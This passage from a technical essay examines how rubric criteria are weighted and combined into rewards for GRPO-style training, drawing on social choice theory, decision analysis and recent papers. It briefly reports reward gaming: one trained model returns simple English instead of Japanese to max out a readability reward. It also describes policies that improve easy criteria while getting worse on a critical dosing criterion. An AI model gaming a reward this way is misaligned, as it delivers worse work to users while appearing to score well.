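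Majority rule puts A ahead of B by two dimensions to one, but with more than two answers it may not produce a winner. Suppose three new answers are rated, from best to worst, P, Q, R on accuracy; Q, R, P on completeness; and R, P, Q on clarity. Then P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each on two of the three dimensions.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other rules have problems too. Applied to rubrics, his theorem concerns four conditions:

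1. The rule gives a complete and transitive ranking for every possible combination of orders on the dimensions.
2. If one answer is better than another on every dimension, it ranks higher overall.
3. The overall order of two answers depends only on how those two compare on each dimension.
4. No single dimension decides every comparison on which it has a strict preference.

With three or more answers, no rule satisfies all four conditions. If a rule meets the first three, one dimension, such as accuracy, must decide every comparison between answers that differ on it.

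Dropping the third condition allows rules such as the Borda count, which gives points for an answer's position on each dimension. With only A and B, A wins. Adding two more answers can change this. Both score 3 for accuracy, which places them between B and A, and both rank below A and B on the other two dimensions. First place earns three points and last place earns none, so A gets 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 points and B gets 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. B now wins, although both added answers are worse than B on every dimension.

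A weighted sum avoids Arrow's conclusion by using the scores' numerical values as well as their order. But if those values are arbitrary, recoding each dimension separately can still reverse the order of A and B. Arrow's theorem shows that no formula can fix this without giving up one of the four conditions.

### How much comparability each rule needs

Amartya Sen traced the difficulty to how little information Arrow's voters provide, and asked what becomes possible with more. Translated into ratings, the main cases are:

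| What the ratings record | Changes that preserve it | Rule this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Order on each dimension | Any separate recoding of each dimension | One dimension decides |
| Equal steps on each dimension, no common unit | A separate multiplier and constant for each dimension | One dimension decides |
| Levels that mean the same on every dimension | One shared recoding | Rank by the lowest rating |
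| Equal steps in a common unit | A shared multiplier, separate constants | Weighted sum |

Adding scores from different dimensions requires a common unit as well as equal steps within each dimension. Sen proved that Arrow's conclusion still holds when each dimension has its own interval scale but shares no unit with the others. A developer could therefore ensure that the accuracy ratings and the clarity ratings each have equal steps and still have no basis for adding them.

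Having comparable levels across dimensions permits different rules than having a common unit does. If a 3 means the same level of quality on every dimension, ranking by the lowest rating puts B first. Majority judgment, which ranks by the median and also requires grades to have a shared meaning, would put A first. Balinski and Laraki (2010) proposed this voting method in *Majority judgment* as a way past Arrow's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that most researchers in the field now treat the theorem as a reason to study what becomes possible when an assumption is relaxed.

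Another objection is that a rubric doesn't need to handle every possible combination of orders. Morreau (2015) raises this objection to Okasha's argument in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*. Voters could have ranked the candidates differently, but the simplicity of Copernican astronomy is fixed, so the criteria can't rank the rival theories in every conceivable way. On this view, Arrow's first condition is too strong.

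The objection holds for a single choice between finished answers, whose qualities are fixed. It is weaker for a rule that a developer chooses in advance and applies to thousands of prompts, because the judge will score answers with many combinations of strengths and weaknesses, and training may produce new combinations. Some versions of Arrow's theorem also require only a sufficiently varied set of combinations. A developer who relies on the objection should therefore show which combinations don't occur and that the chosen rule works on the rest.

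### When neither answer seems better

Conjoint measurement starts from a complete ordering of whole answers, and some philosophers deny that one always exists. For example, one reply to a patient with a frightening diagnosis might be precise and thorough but cold, while another is kind and easy to follow but leaves out much of the detail. A careful physician might not think either reply is better.

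Even if neither reply is better than the other, they may not be equally good. We can test this by adding one useful detail to the thorough reply, which makes it better than it was. If the original replies were exactly equal, the improved one must also be better than the kind reply. If it isn't, the originals were not equal.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and for whom a slightly better legal career would still not be better than the musical one. Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurability, and he took incommensurable options to be incomparable.

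Ruth Chang accepts all of the argument except that last step. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Chang proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, and calls options related in this way "on a par". Chang compares, for example, the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. The example uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

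This reasoning is a little too close to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, yet removing enough grains does. The small-improvement argument doesn't depend on this reasoning, and it is enough to show a problem with summing. Either two totals are equal or one is larger, and if they are equal, any improvement that raises one of them breaks the tie. So no choice of weights can represent a pair of replies that stays unranked after a small improvement to one of them. A program that sums the ratings will still rank the two replies to the patient, and GRPO will reinforce the one with the higher total.

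### Broome's reply from vagueness

John Broome thinks such cases are merely vague. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (2009), he asks whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge and answers that nothing determines which is. "More impressive" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. On a common account of vagueness, one can make a vague word precise in several acceptable ways, and a statement that uses the word is definitely true only if it is true under all of them.

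This account fits rubric weights well. Suppose "better answer" is vague because any weight on accuracy from 1 to 2 would be acceptable, with the other weights fixed at 1. A beats B at weights below 1.5 and loses at weights above it, so neither is definitely better. If a small edit raises B's clarity from 3 to 3.5, the edited answer is better than B at every weight but beats A only at weights above 1.25, so it is still not definitely better than A. This matches the pattern in the small-improvement argument, even though each weight on its own gives an ordinary ranking.

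Broome originally relied on the collapsing principle, under which, if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He later concedes, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), that the principle has exceptions. Luke Elson's counterexample is a traveller who prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, so France must be definitely large. But it also implies that China is definitely better than France, so France must be definitely not large.

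Broome's remaining case rests mainly on a puzzle about successive choices. Suppose someone picks A over the edited version of B, and the next day picks the original B over A. If the options are incommensurable in Raz's sense, each choice seems permissible, yet the person ends up with the original B after turning down the better, edited version. If the weight is vague instead, the first choice requires a weight of at most 1.25 and the second a weight of at least 1.5. No weight meets both requirements, so one of the choices was wrong, even if nothing determines which one.

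The example also gives developers a reason to use a sum with fixed weights, since it rules out making both choices, as a judge that compares answers two at a time could.

Chang replies, in another chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, that vagueness doesn't explain why hard cases are hard. If someone is borderline bald, we can settle the matter by stipulating where baldness begins. But if someone is torn between banking and interior design, stipulating that banking is the better career leaves the question open. Similarly, setting the weight on accuracy to 1.4 ranks A first, but a physician can still reasonably ask whether A is the better answer.

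I find Broome's account more useful for rubrics because it gives developers a way to check a hard comparison. If the order of two answers changes within the range of weights the developer would defend, the total does not show that either is better. The developer could treat such pairs as ties or leave them out of training. Chang's objection is still a reason not to narrow the range of weights for convenience.

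### How decision analysts find exchange rates

Swing weighting is a standard procedure in decision analysis for setting weights, and the idea goes back at least to Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The analyst asks a decision-maker to imagine an option with the worst level of every attribute, and to say which attributes they would most like to move to the best level. Each weight then describes a particular improvement in an attribute rather than the attribute's general importance.

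*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), guidance for British officials, explains how to weight and add scores on different criteria. A group of experts and stakeholders first scores the options on each criterion, usually from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. The group then picks the criterion whose swing from worst to best matters most and gives it a weight of 100. A criterion whose swing matters half as much gets 50. Analysts rescale the weights to add up to 100%, calculate each option's weighted total, and test whether the ranking changes under other plausible weights.

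In the running example, physicians would imagine an answer rated 1 on everything and choose which rating to raise to 5. Suppose they choose accuracy, then judge that the same increase would be half as valuable for completeness and a quarter as valuable for clarity. The weights are 100, 50 and 25, so one point of accuracy is worth two points of completeness or four points of clarity. B's weighted average is 3.86 and A's is 3.29. These averages still assume that every one-point step on the same scale has equal value. In full swing weighting, the physicians would also score the levels between 1 and 5, so that equal differences in score represent equal differences in value.

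*Multi-criteria analysis* uses a family choosing a toaster to show that an important criterion can have a small swing, meaning that the best and worst options differ little on it. The father cares most about even toasting, but every toaster on the shortlist toasts well, so the family gives evenness only 15 points out of 100. They give 30 points to the £12 price difference between the cheapest and most expensive toasters, and 15 to a warming rack. Since the rack gets half as many points as the £12 difference, the family has valued it at £6, and can ask whether they would really pay that much.

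For a rubric, the swing should instead run from the worst to the best level that the scale defines, which the manual calls global scaling. The family's weights suit one shortlist, but a rubric's weights usually stay fixed while the answers change. Accuracy should not get a low weight just because the current answers are all accurate, since later answers may not be.

Parnell and Trainor report that even after students say they understand swing weights, they go back to weighting measures by importance. To prevent this, Parnell and Trainor use a grid that sorts each measure by its importance and by how widely it varies, with rules about which cells must get higher weights. The US Army used the grid to compare about 100 installations for a 2005 round of base closures, and three experienced analysts needed several hours just to define its categories.

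Swing weighting still leaves the results imprecise. In an invented example in the British guidance, one option leads another by 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight on one criterion from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others to compensate, puts the second option ahead by 83 to 82.5. The choice then goes back to the stakeholders for discussion.

### Where rubric weights come from

Rubric authors seldom seem to set weights by judging exchange rates between dimensions. Many systems use equal weights for lack of data, without making that judgment. Gunjal and colleagues did set weights by hand, but they assigned them to labels such as Essential and Optional, which describe importance. The British guidance rules out setting weights by importance alone when officials appraise options.

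Pass/fail criteria make the difference smaller, because the swing is always from fail to pass. A rubric writer who asks how bad it would be to miss a criterion is already close to making a swing judgment. But answers can fail the same criterion by very different amounts. One answer to the bicarbonate question might miss the right dose by a little and another by a factor of ten, and the same weight has to suit both.

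The labels also imply trades that the rubric writers may not have considered. In the bicarbonate rubric, two Important criteria, weighted 0.7 each, together outweigh the dose, an Essential criterion weighted 1.0. A developer could ask a physician to choose between an answer that gets only the dose wrong and an answer that gets the dose right but fails two Important criteria. If the physician prefers the second, the dose needs a weight above 1.4. If the right dose should outweigh all three Important criteria, it needs a weight above 2.1. All Essential criteria share the same weight, so raising it would also change the trades on every other prompt that has one.

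The same reading applies to HealthBench's hemophilia example, where a response gains 10 points for including emergency help and loses 10 for omitting it. That difference of 20 points is two and a half times the 8 points for exact dosing. Counting the omission twice was a reasonable way to express that rate if the physicians intended it, but the rate is accidental if they chose each number separately as a measure of importance.

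HealthBench has far too many criteria to hold a workshop on each. It would take less work to have physicians compare whole answers to a sample of the prompts, especially answers with close totals that fail different criteria. If the physicians often prefer the answer with the lower total, either the weights are wrong or no weighted sum fits their judgments.

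## Stated weights and actual influence

Physicians can decide how many points of clarity a point of accuracy is worth, but that weight alone doesn't determine how often accuracy decides which answer ranks higher. That also depends on how much the accuracy scores vary and whether other scores rise and fall with them. If every answer gets a 4 for accuracy, accuracy has no effect on the ranking, whatever its weight.

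### Weight, spread and overlap

Suppose a total combines accuracy, with a weight of 0.8, and style, with a weight of 0.2. The two scores are independent. Accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, because most answers are about equally accurate, and style scores have a standard deviation of 1.2. Each dimension adds the square of its weight times its standard deviation to the variance of the total:

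| | Weight | Standard deviation | Product | Product squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.0256 | 31% |
| Style | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.0576 | 69% |

Accuracy has 80% of the weight but accounts for less than a third of the variance in the total score. If both scores are normally distributed, the better-styled of two random answers gets the higher total 81% of the time, and the more accurate one does so 69% of the time. Accuracy would need twelve times the weight of style, instead of four times, to account for 80% of the variance.

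A wider spread in style scores doesn't by itself mean the developer should raise accuracy's weight. One point of accuracy still offsets four points of style, as the developer specified. If the answers really differ that much more in style, style should decide more of the comparisons. The spread is a problem when it comes from the judge. For example, a judge that can't check the facts might rate almost every answer 3 or 4 for accuracy while using the whole scale for style. The developer can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone.

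A pass/fail criterion with pass rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest when half the answers pass. Suppose 95% of answers to the bicarbonate question get the dose right and 50% explain why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. The explanation has a weight of 0.7 and the dose has a weight of 1.0, but the explanation contributes about 2.6 times as much variance to the total score.

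When scores are not independent, the share of criterion j in the variance of the total T is

wⱼ Cov(sⱼ, T) / Var(T)

Three criteria that check the same fact, each with a weight of 1, behave like one criterion with a weight of 3. Together they contribute nine times the variance of a single criterion, whereas three unrelated criteria would contribute three times. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two answers about longer hours. The answer that gives a recommendation satisfying three overlapping criteria scores higher than the one that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks.

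Correlation between criteria can also cancel or reverse the effect of a weight. Suppose concision and completeness have equal weights, their standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.4, and their correlation is −0.7 because complete answers tend to be long. The correlation between concision and the total is then about −0.27. More concise answers get lower totals on average, even though the rubric gives points for concision.

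### Reward gain imbalance

Fan and colleagues studied how the judge can give criteria unequal influence. They score criteria by the judge's log-probabilities, so a judge that is very sure of a verdict produces a large number. They define a criterion's reward gain, Δ, as its average score among answers that satisfy it minus its average score among answers that don't. Satisfying criterion k raises the expected total by wₖΔₖ rather than by the stated weight wₖ. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains on one dataset averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

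To see what this does to a ranking, they split the difference between two answers' rewards into three parts:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

B is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain, so it depends only on how many more criteria answer i satisfies. G is the effect of the unequal gains and is positive when the better answer satisfies the criteria with larger gains. E is the part due to the judge's deviations from its typical scores.

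In one example, three equally weighted criteria have gains of 12, 3 and 3, which average 6. Answer i satisfies the last two and answer j only the first. Because i satisfies one more criterion than j, B = 6/3 = 2. But G = (3 + 3 − 12 − 6)/3 = −4, so j's total is 2 higher even without noise.

On the same dataset, Mistral-7B's scores ordered 99.00% of pairs correctly when G was positive and 86.44% when it was negative. Some gap in accuracy was inevitable because G is part of the reward difference. The figures mainly show that unequal gains are large enough to matter.

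Equalizing the gains, the obvious repair, usually lowered accuracy when Fan and colleagues tried it. They used the true labels to rescale each criterion so that failing answers averaged 0 and passing answers averaged 1. This removed G completely, but the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26% on one dataset and from 14.87% to 12.39% on another. They also tried it on pass/fail verdicts and probabilities, and accuracy fell in five of the six combinations of score type and dataset.

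Equalizing the gains fails because it also rescales the noise. If the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 3 on every criterion, dividing by a gain of 12 reduces it to 0.25, while dividing by a gain of 3 reduces it only to 1. The criterion that the judge can barely assess then adds four times as much noise as the one it assesses well. The unequal gains were somewhat useful because they gave less influence to the judge's less reliable verdicts.

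Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. For each prompt, their method divides all the judge's scores into a low cluster and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside the range between them to the nearer median. In the example above, an upper limit of 4 would reduce j's score from 12 to 4 and leave i's two scores of 3 unchanged, so i would win by 6 to 4 before averaging.

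Clipping raised the share of fully correct rankings to 77.22% and 16.11% on the two datasets. Replacing Mistral-7B with the stronger judge Qwen3.6-27B, without clipping, raised it much more, to 84.89% and 36.99%. A developer with a weak judge should therefore probably change the judge before trying clipping.

These experiments define the correct order by the number of criteria an answer satisfies. This is reasonable for studying distortions in a sum of equally weighted criteria, but it assumes that every criterion is worth the same. When Fan and colleagues replaced equal weights with the dataset's official importance weights, accuracy fell in four of ten settings and stayed the same in two. The lower accuracy is not evidence that the official weights are wrong, because importance weights are meant to depart from a plain count.

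### Normalizing each reward before adding

GRPO adds the scores first and then divides by the standard deviation of the totals within the group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove what this implies for several rewards added together. In a very large group, the correlation between reward i and the advantage that GRPO calculates is

(σᵢ² + Σ Cov(Rᵢ, Rⱼ)) / (σσᵢ)

where the sum runs over the other rewards, σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i and σ is that of the total. For the weighted accuracy and style scores above, the correlations are 0.55 and 0.83, so an update pushes harder toward style.

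One experiment on English-to-Japanese translation used two rewards, one for fidelity to the source text and one for readability. Readability scores varied more than fidelity scores. After ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its fidelity score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by returning simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, which took no part in training, preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

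MO-GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward and divides by that reward's standard deviation before adding the rewards together. With this change, Llama's readability rose slightly to 0.69 and its fidelity to 0.66, and GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations 68.8% of the time. Changing a reward's units, such as scoring it from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, doesn't affect the result.

A drawback of standardizing each criterion within a group is that the relative weight of two criteria depends on which other answers are in the group. If half the answers in a group of sixteen pass a criterion, passes and failures end up two standard deviations apart. If only one answer fails, they end up about four apart, so the same criterion counts about twice as much. The extra weight is useful if the lone failure is a dangerous omission, but harmful if the judge failed that answer by mistake.

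In a group of two answers, normalization gives +1 to the higher-rated answer and −1 to the other on each dimension where they differ, however large the difference, so the sum becomes a majority vote among the dimensions. An answer rated 1 for accuracy, 5 for completeness and 5 for clarity would beat one rated 5, 4 and 4 by two dimensions to one, even though the second has the higher ordinary sum, 13 to 11. In larger groups, normalized scores keep more information about the size of differences, but they still depend on the other answers in the group.

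*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) developed nearly the same procedure for a different reason. With two answers and two pass/fail rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better answer passes one more reward or two more. GDPO normalizes each reward separately, so passing two more produces twice the advantage of passing one more. It then rescales the results across the whole training batch. In five training runs on calling software tools, GDPO raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.2% under GRPO to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%.

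GDPO applies any weights after normalization, which changes their effect. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, accuracy would account for 94% of the variance, up from 31%. A developer can't move a set of weights from one method to the other and expect the same trade-offs.

### When changing a weight has little effect

Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 should have let the model write longer solutions when it needed them. But under GRPO, the share of overlong answers on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, changed by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points. It rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

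Suppose that writing briefly raises the chance of meeting the length limit by 80 percentage points and lowers the chance of a correct answer by 10. If correctness has a weight of 1, writing briefly increases the expected total reward whenever the length reward has a weight above 0.125. Any two weights above that threshold therefore lead to the same behaviour, even if one is several times the other.

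Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, accuracy on the AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length then steadily increased the number of long answers, as expected. However, the reward was no longer a plain weighted sum, because a wrong answer earned nothing for being short.

### Weights that adapt to the policy

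If every answer in a group passes a criterion, or every answer fails it, that criterion contributes nothing to a GRPO update. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, therefore separate a criterion's importance in the finished answer from its usefulness for training the current policy. Their method, POW3R, keeps the human weights for evaluation but, during training, shifts weight toward criteria that currently distinguish the policy's answers from one another.

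Across three models and two datasets, POW3R beat ordinary GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 25% to 40% as many training steps. Other researchers found smaller but consistent gains. POW3R finished about 0.9 points above ordinary GRPO in the main experiment by Yazdani and colleagues. *RAR²* (2026) compared it with a weighted sum on medical and professional tasks, with three runs per condition, and found average gains of 1.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.8 for a 30-billion-parameter one.

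The danger is that differences between verdicts may come from an inconsistent judge. If a judge passes every answer with probability q, independently of its quality, the verdicts vary most when q is one half, and all of that variation is noise. POW3R would treat such a criterion as informative. More generally, *RAR²* splits the variance of a verdict into two parts:

Var(verdict) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

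Here q is the judge's probability of passing a given answer. The first part reflects stable differences between answers, and the second reflects the judge's inconsistency on the same answer. One verdict per answer gives only the sum of the two, so a developer must ask the judge about the same answer at least twice to separate them.

On HealthBench, criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal. *RAR²* drops a criterion from a group's reward when repeated verdicts give too little evidence of stable differences. Developers can exempt chosen criteria, such as calling for emergency help. The method scored 1.6 and 1.9 points above POW3R on average.

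### Checking experts' weights

All of these methods take the importance weights as given or ignore them. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, asked whether experts' weights are any good. They used 60 expert-written rubrics, half for professional tasks and half for technical command-line work. GPT-5.5 generated five relevant specialists for each task, and this simulated panel voted on whether each criterion was essential.

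In twelve rubrics, every criterion got the same level of support, so the criteria could not be ranked by support. In the other 48, the average rank correlation between the experts' weights and the panel's votes was 0.195. Ten of the correlations were negative, meaning those rubrics tended to give more points to criteria that fewer panellists considered essential.

This is a reason to check the weights, but weak evidence that ten sets of them are wrong. The panel was one language model playing five roles, and the human authors may have had information about the tasks that the model lacked. Five yes/no votes also allow only six levels of support, so a couple of debatable votes could give a short rubric a negative correlation. Both the panel and the human authors were judging importance, which doesn't determine how much of one criterion should make up for a shortfall in another.

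Another of their measures takes the worst case for each rubric, in which an answer fails one criterion that most of the panel called essential and passes everything else. On average, such an answer earns 95% of the points. Long rubrics make this hard to avoid, because an answer that fails any one of twenty equally weighted criteria still earns 95%.

Checking the wording of the criteria won't reveal bad weights. When Aich and colleagues moved weight from essential criteria to others without changing any text, only one of their 17 general measures of rubric quality changed, the one that uses the weights in its calculation.

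### Weights from pairwise comparisons

Yang and colleagues try to obtain better weights by giving GPT-4.1 a simpler task than assigning numbers to a whole rubric. The model compares two criteria at a time and chooses the one that is more important for the prompt, or neither. It compares each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if both answers agree. The method records each preference as a fixed ratio, α, and uses the principal eigenvector of the matrix of ratios as the weights, so that their ratios come close to the recorded ones. Thomas Saaty introduced this technique in 1977. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model repeats them.

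Nothing in the model's answers determines α, because the model says which criterion matters more and not how much more. Suppose it ranks the correct dose above the explanation, and the explanation above a friendly tone:

| | Dose | Explanation | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights with α = 2 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Weights with α = 5 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

With α = 2, an answer with only the explanation and the friendly tone scores slightly higher than one with only the correct dose, but with α = 5 it scores much lower. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so the choice of α determines whether a good explanation and a friendly tone can make up for a wrong dose.

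Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each of six benchmarks, where the task is to pick the better of two answers. Accuracy was higher than with equal weights on all six. The largest relative gain was 5.79%, from 0.720 to 0.762, and the smallest was 1.64%, from 0.805 to 0.818. On the four benchmarks where they varied the ratio, results were stable for every tested value from 2 upward, so the gains don't depend on a precise choice of ratio. But changing the ratio can still change the result in individual cases like the one above, even when it makes little difference to average accuracy.

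Pairwise comparisons raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on average. Asking GPT-4.1 for all the weights at once helped less, and on two benchmarks it did worse than equal weights. A method that ignores importance and gives less weight to correlated criteria fell between the two, with an average gain of 1.7 points. Much of the harm from equal weights may therefore come from counting the same thing repeatedly.

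Pairwise comparisons don't necessarily solve that problem. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion and three versions of a minor one, and the model ranks the essential criterion higher in every comparison. With α = 2, the essential criterion gets a weight of 0.4 and the duplicates get 0.2 each, or 0.6 together. Merging the duplicates first would give the essential criterion two-thirds of the weight.

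### The case for equal weights

Older research suggests that choosing weights carefully may be unnecessary. Howard Wainer's *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) and Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) dealt with prediction, such as forecasting students' performance from their test scores and earlier grades. Giving every predictor the same weight usually worked almost as well as using the best-fitting weights. It could work better on new data, because weights fitted to a small sample partly fit its noise.

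The same arithmetic applies to rubrics. If the seven criteria in the bicarbonate rubric are uncorrelated and equally variable, the weighted total has a correlation of 0.96 with a simple count. If every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between the total and the count rises to 0.99. For totals that roughly follow bell curves, the two scoring rules would order about 9% of pairs of responses differently in the first case and 5% in the second, mostly pairs with close totals.

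But equal weights in this research differ somewhat from those in a typical rubric. The researchers first rescale the predictors to have equal standard deviations, so each has a similar influence, and they orient each one so that higher values predict a higher outcome. Rubrics often skip the rescaling. Dawes and Wainer could also check their predictions against an outcome, such as students' later grades, whereas rubrics usually have no such outcome to check against.

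### Averages over many tasks

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker et al., 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks for junior investment bankers, with an average of 150 pass/fail criteria per task, each weighted 1, 3, 5 or 10. The models finished in the same order in each of three runs, which shows that averaging removes most of the random variation. But every run used the same weights, so the stable ranking doesn't show how much the weights matter.

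The scores by category show how the ranking depends on the weights, because each one is the total a model would get if all the other categories had a weight of zero. GPT-5.4 had the highest total and led on following instructions, internal consistency and transparency. Claude Opus 4.6 led on client readiness and on risk and compliance. A bank that gave those two categories enough weight would rank Opus 4.6 above GPT-5.4.

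A developer can measure this sensitivity directly. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, describe a measure of stability as the share of acceptable weightings that produce the same ranking. In their example, a hiring committee scores three candidates on aptitude and experience:

| Candidate | Aptitude | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 95 |
| B | 99 | 89 |
| C | 84 | 94 |

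With weights that add up to 1, A leads B if aptitude's weight is below 0.75. C cannot come first, because A is better on both criteria. The committee can therefore drop C without discussing the weights, and needs to discuss them only if someone would defend a weight of 0.75 or more on aptitude. Chen and Jagadish's own measure also gives partial credit to weightings that change only minor parts of the ranking. They caution that a stable ranking is not necessarily an appropriate one.

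Models often differ in general ability, which makes their rankings even less sensitive to the weights. If one model passes each criterion 80% of the time and another passes each 60% of the time, any positive weights that sum to 1 give average totals of 0.80 and 0.60. Smaller differences that favour one model on some tasks and the other on the rest tend to cancel in the average.

### Why training is more sensitive

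A training algorithm changes the policy in whatever way raises the reward, rather than sampling at random from the answers existing models write. It can therefore create answers on which two weightings disagree.

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one for the correct dose and nine for presentation, and the policy starts by passing each of them 80% of the time. Training raises the pass rate on every presentation criterion to 100% but lowers the pass rate on the dose to 50%. The average total rises from 0.80 to 0.95. If the dose should carry half the weight, the correct total falls from 0.80 to 0.75. Both weightings give the untrained policy the same score and rank it above a policy that passes every criterion 60% of the time, but only the equal weighting shows an improvement from training.

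A high correlation between two sets of weights still gives some protection. If the policy could improve equally easily in every direction, following the equal weights in the bicarbonate example would achieve 96% of the gain available under the stated ones. The large losses occur when some criteria are much easier to satisfy than others, because the policy then improves mostly on those. The length reward in Liu and colleagues' experiment and the readability reward in Ichihara and colleagues' were both much easier to satisfy than the rewards they were combined with.

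The training results fit this account. Yang and colleagues trained three models with rewards that used either equal weights or weights from pairwise comparisons, then measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to a reference model's, adjusting for length. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate was 16.7% before training, 19.1% with equal weights and 23.5% with weights from pairwise comparisons. The corresponding figures were 30.1%, 33.8% and 37.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 42.1%, 43.7% and 46.4% for Qwen3-4B. For all three models, changing the weights raised the rate by at least as much as training with equal weights had.

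Fan and colleagues' clipping had a similar effect. They trained Mistral-7B three times with each version of the reward and had a separate model score Mistral's writing from 10 to 100. The average score rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with unclipped rewards and to 52.2 with clipped ones. Clipping also changes the gaps between rewards, and GRPO uses those gaps, so better rankings may explain only part of the improvement.

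A benchmark ranking can hold under every reasonable set of weights even if the chosen weights are unsafe to train on. A more relevant test is to save answers from several points in a training run and score them under each set. If the totals rise during training under the chosen weights but fall under another set that physicians would also accept, the policy has improved on some criteria while getting worse on others, a trade that the chosen weights should not have rewarded.

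## What training needs from the number

Suppose a developer has settled on weights and accepts how the total ranks any two answers. That ranking is enough for uses that depend only on which total is higher. Other uses also depend on how far apart the totals are, and training with a penalty for drifting away from the original model depends on the size of the unit as well.

### Picking an answer and comparing averages

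The least demanding use of the total is to generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one that scores highest. Doubling the totals or replacing them with ranks doesn't change which answer is kept. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) therefore argues that a reward used in this way only has to put the answers in the right order. But recoding the separate ratings before adding them can still reverse the order, as it did for A and B.

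Comparing averages requires more. Suppose the reward is a single rating from 1 to 5, so that no weights are involved. One policy always earns a 3, and another earns a 1 or a 5 with equal probability.

| Values of the ratings 1 to 5 | Steady policy's average | Erratic policy's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 12 | 5 | 6 |

All three codings rank single answers identically, but they rank the policies differently. The steady policy has the higher average if going from 1 to 3 is worth more than going from 3 to 5. A rubric total has the same problem however well its weights are chosen, because a benchmark score and the expected reward that training is meant to raise are both averages of this kind.

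### Expected reward as utility

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when averaging values this way gives the right answer. They set conditions on a person's preferences between gambles. The person must rank any two gambles consistently, no outcome can be so good or bad that even the smallest chance of it always decides the choice, and mixing two gambles with the same third one must never reverse their order. If these conditions hold, we can assign each outcome a utility so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique except for a positive multiplier and an added constant, so they form an interval scale.

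A developer could find the spacing of a rating scale by asking a physician to choose between two policies, one that always earns a 3 and one that earns a 5 with probability p and a 1 otherwise. If the developer sets the value of a 1 at 0 and the value of a 5 at 9, a physician who is indifferent when p is 5/9 values a 3 at 5. Indifference at 1/9 for a 2 and at 8/9 for a 4 would complete the recoding 0, 1, 5, 8, 9. A physician who considers answers rated 1 dangerous might want a much higher chance of a 5 before giving up a certain 3. Using the labels 1 to 5 as rewards assumes that the physician is indifferent at 1/2 for a 3.

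Conjoint measurement compares whole answers without involving chance, so it can't show whether average scores rank policies correctly. A physician might agree with every ranking of answers that a weighted sum produces and still prefer a policy that always scores 11 to one that scores 7 or 15 with equal probability, even though both average 11.

### Which changes leave the best policy the same

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward that leave various results of training unchanged. When a model answers a single prompt once, the best policy always gives an answer with the highest reward, so any change that keeps the order of the rewards also keeps the best policy. If training reached that policy on every prompt, the spacing between rewards would not matter.

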